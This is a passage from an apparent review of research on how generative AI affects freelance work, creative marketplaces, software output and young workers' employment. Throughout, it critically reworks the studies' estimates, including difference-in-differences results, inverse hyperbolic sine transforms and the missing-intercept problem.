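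The records don't show hiring outside the platform, though. If a client gives the next job to an employee, or hires a familiar freelancer directly to avoid the platform's fee, the data show the same lost job as when the client uses ChatGPT. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) cites earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes, which suggests that such moves are limited. The lack of data on hours is probably a bigger problem. Most contracts have a fixed price, so a freelancer who finishes in half the time looks as busy as before.

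### Falling demand for writing and coding

Hui and colleagues followed about 80,000 individual freelancers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job postings instead, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, counted postings, bids and payments. All three studies used difference-in-differences around ChatGPT's launch:

| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
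|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Upwork | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Data | January 2022 to April 2023 | July 2021 to July 2023 | September 2021 to August 2023 |
| Exposed work | Writing, proofreading, copy-editing | Writing, software, engineering | Job types with high AI exposure |
| Comparison | Less affected occupations | Data entry, audio, video | Job types with low AI exposure |
| Result | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% | Postings −21% | Postings −22%, value of contracts −32% |

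The 2% looks tiny beside the other two studies' results, but it is not really a percentage. Hui and colleagues transformed each freelancer's monthly job count with the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. Most freelancers start no job in a typical month, and with so many zeros a change of −0.02 can stand for a much larger percentage fall. Two of the study's other estimates are easier to read. The chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and freelancers who did start one took 4.7% fewer:

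0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86, a fall of about 14%

The estimate for earnings has the same problem. If the researchers had measured earnings in cents instead of dollars, the 5.2% would have become about 11%, because the change adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to log earnings in every month with income and nothing in months without it. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, since it holds in several other models and when the same freelancers are compared with themselves a year earlier. The loss may be larger still, because the data exclude anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

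Demirci and colleagues' 21% depends heavily on the comparison group. They describe data entry, audio and video as manual work, but a chatbot can also sort and reformat data. Their February 2024 draft gives the average log of weekly postings for each kind of work before and after the launch, which is enough to recalculate the result with different comparisons:

| Comparison | Writing | Software, apps and websites | Engineering | All three |
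|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, audio and video (published) | −30% | −21% | −10% | −21% |
| Data entry only | −22% | −11% | 0% | −12% |
| Audio and video only | −34% | −25% | −16% | −25% |

The second row understates ChatGPT's effect if ChatGPT caused part of the fall in data entry, and the third row overstates it if clients were cutting back on routine office work for other reasons. Writing lost at least a fifth of its postings on any of these comparisons, but engineering may have lost none. Demirci and colleagues also found that postings fell more for kinds of work that people often searched for together with "ChatGPT", which makes a general slump a less likely explanation.

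As few as 25% of postings on that platform led to a hire, so the fall in postings could overstate the loss of paid work if clients turned to ChatGPT mainly for jobs they would never have filled. Liu and colleagues' data are evidence against this, because the value of completed contracts fell more than the number of postings did.

The three studies have different results for image generators such as Midjourney, which also appeared in 2022. Demirci and colleagues found 17% fewer postings for graphic design and 3D modelling, and Hui and colleagues found losses for designers about as large as those for writers. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect.

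Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, hourly rate, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Whichever measure they used, the stronger group did not clearly lose less. They also suggest that the best freelancers lost more, perhaps because AI narrowed the gap in quality while those freelancers kept their prices high. The claim that the best lost more is doubtful, because someone who rarely gets work has little to lose on the study's scale, so an equal percentage loss for everyone would look like a larger loss for the busiest.

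### More bidders for each job

In Liu and colleagues' exposed job types, bids fell by 17% while postings fell by 22%, so more freelancers competed for each remaining job. They directly estimate that bids per job rose by about 15%, but the falls in postings and bids imply a rise of only about 5%. The difference may come from adding 1 to every count before taking logs, which distorts small categories. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports more competition.

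Competition increased partly because AI helped freelancers as well as clients. For someone who can finish a job faster, bidding can still be worthwhile even if the chance of winning is lower. AI also let people bid for work they could not have done before. Liu and colleagues found that many turned to programming, which paid $345 per job on average, compared with $239 for other work.

Demand for programming was shrinking about as fast as demand for other exposed work, so these freelancers were moving into a crowded market. Converted from logs, the estimates are as follows:

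| Change relative to less exposed work | Programming | Other exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | −18% | −21% |
| Bids | −8% | −21% |
| Bids per job | +22% | +9% |

The number of newly registered freelancers did not differ between programming and other exposed work, so the extra bids probably came from people already on the platform. Skilled freelancers shifted toward programming the most. Programming's share of the jobs they bid for rose by 7 percentage points among those with top ratings, compared with 1.4 points among all other freelancers.

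Freelancers who stayed in exposed work without changing skills lost 21% of their earnings, while those who moved towards programming had no significant loss. The second group were more skilled to begin with and might have done better anyway, so the difference doesn't show that moving towards programming protected their income. Such moves also complicate the estimates, because a freelancer who leaves exposed work for a comparison category adds competition there.

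### What prices add to a count of jobs

A fall in the number of jobs does not show how much income freelancers lost, and a steady number can hide a large loss. AI can change the market in at least three ways, and prices help to tell them apart:

| What AI changes | Price of a given job | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Clients do more of the work themselves | Falls | Falls |
| Freelancers need less time per job | Falls | Rises |
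| Clients start more projects that need a freelancer | Rises | Rises |

Demand and pay can fall together. Suppose clients buy 100 articles a month at $100 each. AI then lets them write some articles themselves, and freelancers respond by cutting their price to $70, which keeps sales at 95. The number of jobs has fallen by only 5%, but freelancers' total income has fallen by about a third, from $10,000 to $6,650.

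Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that the value of contracts per posting fell by about 9%. Lower prices, smaller jobs or fewer hires per posting could each explain this.

Average pay can also mislead in the opposite direction. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the remaining jobs in exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid. If a market has 60 simple jobs at $100 and 40 complex ones at $400, the average is $220. If clients give half the simple jobs to AI, the average rises to $271, although nobody earns more for the same work. The same effect made Stack Overflow's questions longer on average. To measure a change in pay, researchers have to compare similar jobs or follow the same freelancers over time.

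Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied how much clients care about price when choosing whom to hire. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts a freelancer's number of contracts from the posted hourly rate and three signs of skill, or human capital: their self-description, their education and past jobs, and their reputation on the site. They then calculated how much each of these four inputs contributed to each prediction.

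After ChatGPT's launch, the contribution of the three signs of skill fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as labour becoming a commodity. If AI makes everyone's output more alike, clients have less reason to pay for experience.

The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed work, so at least one contribution had to fall. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does, so if clients need fewer translators, the word "translator" starts to predict fewer contracts. The model then lowers the contribution of translators' profiles, even if clients choose among translators as before.

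Siddiq and Zhang also report that the gap in demand between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 6% more in the most exposed work. But they measure demand as the log of one plus the number of contracts, so the gap also narrows when both groups lose the same percentage of their contracts. A freelancer who drops from 10 contracts a quarter to 9 loses 0.095 on this scale. A freelancer who gets one contract every five quarters, and whose chance of getting one also falls by 10%, loses about 0.014 on average.

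The study's comparison of expensive and cheap freelancers is more convincing, because price was almost unrelated to the strength of a profile. In the most exposed work, demand shifted towards the cheaper half by 3% over the whole period, which is not statistically significant, but by a significant 8% in the last four quarters. The study cannot show how far pay fell, because its hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026. Someone who halved their rate in 2024 to keep clients would be classed as cheap for the whole period.

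Upwork also changed its fees during this period. It had taken 20% of the first $500 that a freelancer earned from each client, 10% up to $10,000 and 5% above that. In May 2023 it moved to a flat 10%, and in May 2025 it began charging between 0% and 15%. The flat fee let freelancers keep more of their first $500 from each client and less of anything above $10,000, which could have helped newcomers at the expense of established freelancers. This would bias Siddiq and Zhang's results only if it affected exposed work more than other work. Hui and colleagues' data end before either change.

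### The inflection point

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, found that ChatGPT reduced translators' work and earnings but increased those of web developers. They used difference-in-differences on data from a large freelance platform from May 2022 to October 2023. They explain both results with one theory, in which AI helps workers until it reaches an inflection point and then harms them.

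In their model, better AI does two things. It lowers a freelancer's cost of doing a job, and it shrinks the market because clients can do more for themselves. A standard model of competition, with invented numbers, shows how this produces a turning point. Suppose that four freelancers compete, and that the price of a job equals the market's potential, a, minus the total number of jobs sold. If each job costs a freelancer c in time and effort, each of them sells (a − c) ÷ 5 jobs:

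| AI | Market potential (a) | Cost of a job (c) | Jobs per freelancer | Price | Earnings after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $50 | 10 | $60 | $100 |
| Basic | $100 | $35 | 13 | $48 | $169 |
| Good | $90 | $30 | 12 | $42 | $144 |
| Very good | $65 | $30 | 7 | $37 | $49 |

Freelancers gain as long as AI lowers the cost of a job by more than it lowers the market's potential. Basic AI cuts costs by $15 per job and takes no clients away. Moving from basic to good AI saves another $5 per job but lowers the market's potential by $10, so the inflection point, where freelancers stop gaining, lies between basic and good AI. Qiao and colleagues call the period before this point the honeymoon phase and the period after it the substitution phase.

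Even in the honeymoon phase, freelancers do not necessarily work more hours. If the only cost of a job is time, valued at a constant hourly rate, a freelancer with basic AI does 30% more jobs but spends 30% less time on each, so total hours fall by 9% (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91).

Qiao and colleagues tested the theory by adding eleven more types of work and treating OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second improvement in AI. Some types of work gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained with ChatGPT and then lost with GPT-4. None lost and then gained, which fits the theory's prediction that a market will not recover after passing the inflection point.

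This is encouraging but fairly weak support. With only thirteen types of work and two dates, the lack of a pattern could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so some of the losses attributed to GPT-4 may be delayed effects of ChatGPT's release.

The gain for web developers is also hard to reconcile with the 18% to 21% falls in programming and software postings on other platforms. Qiao and colleagues followed individual freelancers, and if some freelancers leave, those who remain can each do more jobs even while clients post fewer. But total transactions also rose in the markets where workers gained, so departures cannot fully explain the difference. The platforms may have attracted different clients.

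In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted job postings into 116 skill groups and had GPT-4o label each group as replaceable by AI, complemented by it or unaffected. The sample covered over 3 million postings from about a year on either side of ChatGPT's launch, according to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* Demand fell for replaceable skills such as writing and translation, and grew for complemented and unaffected skills.

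*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports Teutloff and colleagues' finding that, in complementary fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. One occupation can therefore be on both sides of the inflection point, if AI can replace beginners but experts must still direct it. This appears to conflict with Hui and colleagues' finding that experience gave no protection, but their result concerns writers and designers, whose work is easier to replace.

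### Programming on Upwork in 2025 and 2026

If web developers were in a honeymoon phase in 2023, better coding tools should since have pushed them towards the inflection point. The most recent evidence comes from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, who work for OpenAI and Upwork. OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns fees when clients hire people, so both companies benefit from a report that AI and freelancers go well together. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, they found these changes in each category's share of Upwork postings:

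| Category | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

Web development lost more share than any other category, as expected if it has passed its inflection point. But mobile development gained the most, even though AI can write code for phones too. Perhaps more people now start an app with AI and need a developer to finish it, or clients who once wanted a website now want an app. The four categories together gained slightly, so these data do not show that programming as a whole has passed its inflection point.

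A category's share of postings also doesn't show whether its number of jobs rose or fell. Chin and colleagues report that content writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so total postings were falling. Software testing's share grew from 8.1% to 8.7% over the following year, but if total postings fell by 10% in that time, the number of testing jobs would have fallen by about 3%.

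Siddiq and Zhang, whose data run to March 2026, find a growing loss of contracts in exposed work. They estimate the loss at about 7% over the whole period after ChatGPT's launch and nearly 10% in the last four quarters, but do not report programming separately. A good test of the inflection point would follow the earnings of web developers who were on the platform in 2022, including those who later left.

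Chin and colleagues also compared the mix of work on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. In 43 of 63 categories, the pattern fits substitution, meaning the work was either relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or relatively rare in ChatGPT and gained share. If gains and losses were evenly split, chance alone would produce a match in about half of the categories. The other 20 categories do not show that AI complements freelancers, because a category can gain or lose share for reasons unrelated to AI.

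The same report presents AI-related work as a source of larger projects. It counts a posting as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. These postings had fixed budgets 52% larger than others in the same category and month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for them also worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Chin and colleagues suggest that cheaper work encourages clients to attempt more, which would be market expansion.

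That is possible, but the comparison is between different jobs, not between the same clients with and without AI. Connecting a chatbot to a company's records may just be a bigger task than the average software job. Larger budgets would make up for the jobs writers lost only if there were enough of these projects and writers could do them.

### Businesses that replace freelancers with AI subscriptions

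Platform data rarely show what clients do after they stop hiring. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) investigates this using payment records from Ramp, the expense-management software company that employs Stevens. It follows American businesses from 2021 to 2025, including only those that paid a freelance marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022. More than half of the businesses that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later. Over the full period, marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

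Some of this decline would have happened without AI. Businesses hire freelancers for projects that end, so any group selected for using freelancers in early 2022 will use them less later. To see how much of the decline is unusual, one could check how many businesses that used freelancers in early 2019 still did in 2022.

Stevens's main estimate compares businesses that relied heavily on freelancers in 2022 with those that relied on them little. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and raised AI companies' share by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that these businesses spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance work, a 20- to 25-fold saving. These figures are not quite consistent, since 0.8 ÷ 15 is about $0.05 per $1, and a 20- to 25-fold saving corresponds to $0.04 to $0.05.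 The estimate for the next-heaviest users is $0.30, so the ratio is very uncertain.

The comparison also has a problem with parallel trends. The heaviest users spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so part of the later drop in spending may continue a decline that began before ChatGPT.

Shares of spending can also mislead, because the freelancers' share falls when a company's budget grows, even if it spends the same amount on them. A young company might spend $80,000 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers. Three years later, it still spends $80,000 on them, but its budget has grown to $400,000, including $8,000 for AI. The freelancers' share has fallen by 60 points and AI's share has risen by 2, which gives $0.03 of AI spending for each $1 "cut" from freelancers, although the company has cut nothing. Growth like this cannot explain everything, because total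 spending on marketplaces in Stevens's data began to fall in 2024.

Even if a business did replace $1 of freelance work with $0.03 of AI, it might not be getting the same work done. Suppose that it used to pay freelancers $1,000 a month for ten articles. Now an employee writes them with AI, which takes 15 hours at $50 an hour plus a $30 subscription:

| | Freelancers | Employee with AI |
|---|---|---|
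| Payment to freelancers | $1,000 | $0 |
| AI subscription | $0 | $30 |
| Employee's time | $0 | $750 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $780 |

The business saves 22%, although payment records suggest that it replaced $1,000 of labour with $30 of AI and saved 97%. Most of the work has moved to an employee, whose $750 of time could be seen only in payroll records. If the employee produces six articles in that time instead of ten, each costs $130 rather than $100. AI has therefore not produced the same output for 3% of the price, though the business may still prefer this arrangement, for example because the employee knows its products better.

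Stevens's data contain no measure of output. They also omit spending on AI bought from Google or Microsoft and on the engineers who set it up, which makes AI look cheaper than it is. If a business also uses its subscription for many things that freelancers never did, though, counting the whole bill makes AI look too expensive as a replacement for them.

Both Stevens and Ramp (2026) say that replacing freelancers within firms need not reduce total employment. Ramp also predicts that AI will create more roles than it destroys, but records of what existing customers stopped buying cannot support this.

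## Relative losses and the size of the whole market

On freelance marketplaces, postings for writing jobs fell by at least a fifth relative to other work after ChatGPT's launch. That doesn't show whether clients bought less freelance work in total. Difference-in-differences estimates AI's effect on the exposed group minus its effect on the comparison group, so it leaves out any effect the two groups share, which economists call the missing intercept.

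### One estimate, several possible totals

Let E be AI's effect on the number of jobs in an exposed category, and C its effect in the comparison category:

estimate = E − C

change in total = E + C = estimate + 2C

A researcher who knows only the estimate can't work out the total without C. Suppose that each category would have had 100 jobs without AI:

| What AI does | E | C | Estimate | Change in total |
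|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 20 jobs from the exposed to the comparison category | −20 | +20 | −40 | 0 |
| Raises demand by 10% in both | +10 | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| Removes 40 exposed jobs | −40 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Raises demand in both, but more in the comparison category | +20 | +60 | −40 | +80 |

When 20 jobs move from one category to the other, the estimate counts each one twice, as a loss to the first and a gain to the second. The same double counting affects counts of workers when freelancers change category. When demand rises by 10% in both categories, the market grows from 200 jobs to 220 but the estimate is zero. An estimate of −40 is therefore compatible with a market that shrank, stayed the same or grew.

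More data of the same kind would not help, because the time fixed effect in a regression absorbs C.

### Ways to recover the total

Comparing whole regions or markets avoids double counting. If a copywriting job becomes an editing job in the same city, the city's total does not change. These comparisons are less precise because there are far fewer cities than workers. Online work also crosses city borders easily, and a comparison between cities still does not show any effect that reaches all of them.

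A researcher can add a third group that AI should barely affect. Suppose 20 jobs move from copywriting to editing and none move to plumbing. Relative to plumbing, copywriting loses 20 jobs and editing gains 20, so the net change is correctly measured as zero. But the researcher has to know in advance how effects spread between groups. If AI also raises demand for plumbers, the comparison still misses the growth that all three groups share.

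The total sales of AI and human products, including those of new sellers, show the market's actual size. To estimate how large the market would have been without AI, a researcher also needs an earlier trend or another market for comparison, and AI may affect the other market too.

A demand model can predict what buyers would do if the AI products vanished, as Gentzkow's did for the Washington Post's website. It works even if AI has reached every market, but its prediction depends on its assumptions about which products buyers treat as alternatives.

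### AI images in a stock marketplace

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) combines counts of a whole market with a comparison group. It studies a large platform that licenses photographs and illustrations to businesses. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would admit AI-made images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers must label AI images and can't use AI for pictures of real brands. The study treats each of 1,841 search keywords as a market and compares ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with brand names, such as Starbucks.

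Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same project. The 2025 figures below are for the period after the policy took effect, converted from logs:

| Change relative to branded keywords | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists making images without AI | −22% | −29% |
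| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

If sales without the policy are set at 100, total sales in the 2026 version are 182 and sales of human-made images are 72, which leaves 110 for AI images. If all 28 lost human sales went to AI images, diversion accounts for 25% of AI sales and market expansion for the other 75%. The 2025 estimates give 40% and 60%. Substitution and expansion are both large in either version, but the split is uncertain.

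The number of images grew faster than sales, and the 2026 figures imply that a new image's chance of selling fell by about 23% (1.82 ÷ 2.36 = 0.77). Having more images also does not necessarily mean having more choice. The 2025 version found a wider spread of content within each market, but the 2026 version reports that AI images cluster together, which may limit their value to buyers.

The growth in sales may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the sales measure counts only newly published images that have sold at least once. Suppose buyers license 100 images a month, 40 of them new. If buyers then choose AI images over some from the platform's older archive, 73 of the 100 might be new. Measured sales would rise by 82% even though buyers still licensed 100 images. Buyers also pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so extra sales within that allowance bring the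 platform no extra revenue.

The comparison with branded keywords also has a missing intercept, because it cannot detect losses shared by branded and unbranded images. A business that starts using an image generator may cancel its subscription to the platform and stop buying both. Goldberg and Lam consider this unlikely to matter much because the platform's main appeal is reliable sourcing and copyright.

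Human artists may also have moved into branded images, where AI is banned. If that raised branded output by 5%, the true fall in human-made unbranded images would be 11% instead of 15% (1 − 0.85 × 1.05). Goldberg and Lam checked for spillovers with a version of the distance method, giving more weight to branded markets whose images looked least like those in the exposed markets. The results were similar, which suggests that moves between similar subjects did not distort the estimate much, but this check does not address cancelled subscriptions.

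### Three times as many books

Self-published e-books have grown even faster than stock images. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They ran an AI detector on previews of 48,193 books. The share with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% in 2025.

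If 60% of 300,000 monthly releases contain AI text, 120,000 do not, which is roughly the monthly total that NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* gives for late 2022. AI therefore seems to have added titles while the number of human-written ones stayed fairly stable.

Most of the new titles have few readers. Amazon does not publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel estimated readership from the number of customer ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month. Average readership therefore fell, but the number of moderately popular books rose. The 200 most popular releases in each category and month attracted no more readers than before, while books below that rank attracted more readers than books at the same rank used to.

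The study estimates the value to readers as consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. It uses a demand model to compare the surplus from all of a year's releases with the surplus from only the human-written ones. AI books raised the surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

The result depends heavily on a parameter, σ, that measures how far books compete with one another rather than with everything else people could do. If new books are a small part of the assumed market, the model reduces to:

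gain in surplus ≈ (1 − a)^−(1 − σ) − 1

Here a is AI books' share of the year's readership. Working backwards from the 7.2% gives a share of about 12%, even though AI books were over half of the titles. The same formula closely reproduces the study's results for other values of σ, and it also shows how the model divides AI books' readers:

| σ | Gain in surplus, 2025 | Readers diverted from human-written releases | Additional readers |
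|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.443 (main estimate) | 7.2% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 74% | 26% |

The diverted share nearly equals σ, which Reimers and Waldfogel took from their earlier research on the book market, so the split between diversion and expansion is mostly assumed rather than estimated from data on AI books. The "additional" readers include people who would otherwise have read an older book, because the model covers only the year's new releases.

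According to the paper's first version, from January 2026, AI could raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half in the long run. The May figure of 7.2% is narrower because it comes from removing only the books with detected AI text from a single year's releases. It is probably the better guide to what readers have gained so far, although it could be too high if some authors who used AI would have written a book anyway. The newest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, says only that the gain was modest.

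Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors, because authors who were active before 2023 have since released more books, but this is evidence about their output, not their income. With the main value of σ, the model implies that human-written releases had about 5% fewer readers in 2025 than they would have had without AI books.

### More software, but little sign of more use

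In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI help becomes finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more code uploads but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing and testing code. The gap is a reason for caution about estimates of the money value of extra code. For example, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI had raised American code uploads by 2.4% by the end of 2024, and valued its effect on programming at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion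 a year.

More apps have also reached the main marketplaces:

| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 | Total use of new apps in their first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

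Use here means ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* reports a separate Appfigures count in which app releases rose 60% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not expanded the market or helped people find apps that suit them better. The data do make a large increase in the use of new apps unlikely, but they don't fully support this conclusion. The measure leaves out older apps, which AI may have improved, and apps that take longer than three months to find an audience. There is also no counterfactual, so use that held steady might have fallen without AI.

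Their evidence against better matches is the growing share of apps that hardly anyone uses. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share that reached ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, but the number that did so would still have risen if monthly releases had grown by more than half (21 ÷ 14 = 1.5). As with books, the success rate can fall while the number of successes rises. Whether users are better off depends on how much they prefer those apps to the ones they would have used instead, and download counts don't measure that.

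Some new software never reaches a marketplace because people write it for themselves. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that public code uploads were 80% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growing an average of 15% a year. In a survey they cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI.

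National spending data do not show such a shift. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But government statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers build twice as much for the same pay, the figure does not change, so both market expansion and substitution for purchased software could go unrecorded in it.

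Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion as developers continue to thrive* (2026) puts total billings and sales in 2025 at nearly three times the 2019 level. Much of that growth came before AI coding agents, so the increase is not evidence that the new apps met new demand.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales say little about how much they benefit. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives an average value of $124.50 a month:

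$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users = $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. The average is much higher than the value to a typical user, since half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month. The average also depends on where the researchers cut off the curve. About 12% of people refused even $500, so raising the limit to $600 could add up to $12 per user per month, or about $17 billion a year. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the money is real.

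This measures how much users benefit, not how much the market expands. A user may gain a lot from asking a chatbot a question they would otherwise have posted on a forum, and very little from asking one they would otherwise never have bothered to ask.

Adding up individual answers also raises the problem of relative effects again. Nearly half of the users surveyed used AI for work. A worker might want $200 to give it up while their colleagues keep it, but much less if everyone gave it up, because part of its value is in keeping up with them. The $172 billion also leaves out losses to others, such as artists who sell fewer images. It is reasonable evidence that many users value chatbots highly, but not an estimate of what society would lose without them.

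### Who gains when a market grows

In the image marketplace, sales of human-made images and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per artist hardly changed (0.72 ÷ 0.71 = 1.01). The artists who stayed may still have lost sales, because Goldberg and Lam's evidence suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones. If the artists who left had been selling half as much as the average artist, sales by those who stayed fell from 85.5% to 72% of the original total, a loss of 16%.

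In the 2025 version, output of human-made images fell less in markets that mainly show people (about 17%) than in other markets (23%). One possible reason is that the platform requires permission from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is harder to provide for an AI-made face.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied another creative marketplace, where existing creators did better. Orders and total revenue rose after generative AI arrived, and most of the benefit went to established creators rather than newcomers. The growth came mainly from personal rather than commercial orders, which suggests that AI made the service worthwhile for customers with simpler needs.

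In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. They found that after a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not take up AI as a main tool posted less and their illustrations attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists lost less, probably because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next.

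AI can therefore take a large share of existing sellers' customers while the market is growing quickly. It is more useful to ask how much AI substitutes for human work and how much it expands the market than to ask which of the two it does. It is also useful to ask whether the extra sales go to the people who lost the old ones.

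## Employment records and shocks that coincided with ChatGPT

Most people work for an employer, and an employer that needs less work done may simply not replace the next person who leaves. To look for displacement among employees, researchers mostly use difference-in-differences to compare occupations instead of websites. They give each occupation an exposure score, which measures how far AI could do its tasks, and test whether employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind employment in the less exposed ones after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

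Parallel trends is a strong assumption here because the most exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, such as software development, while the least exposed include construction and cleaning. In 2022 American interest rates rose sharply, technology companies began to slow their hiring after the pandemic, and a tax change made research spending more expensive. If any of these events hurt office work more than manual work, the damage would look like an effect of AI.

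### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs after November 2022 and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample, so there was no widespread loss of jobs.

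The 19% is a relative loss. The two most exposed fifths had about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the change in its total employment was:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% = −2%

The comparison also double-counts young people who took less exposed jobs because they could not find work as programmers. Young people as a group still did badly, since employment grew in every older group.

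The previous version of the paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a 16% decline after controlling for firm-level shocks. That method compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month, so a company that cuts all its hiring equally does not affect the result. The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so the difference between them should not be read as growth. By the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

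The within-firm estimates have in fact become weaker. For the 2026 version, the researchers improved the matching of job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes. The estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, converted from logs, are now as follows:

| Version and sample | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −11% | −10% |
| August 2026, same rules for including firms | −5% (not significant) | −12% |
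| August 2026, looser rules | −7% | −11% |

Within firms, employment of young workers does seem to have fallen in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, but the earlier figure of 16% is no longer a good estimate of the decline. Oddly, the decline was smaller in the most exposed fifth than in the second most exposed fifth.

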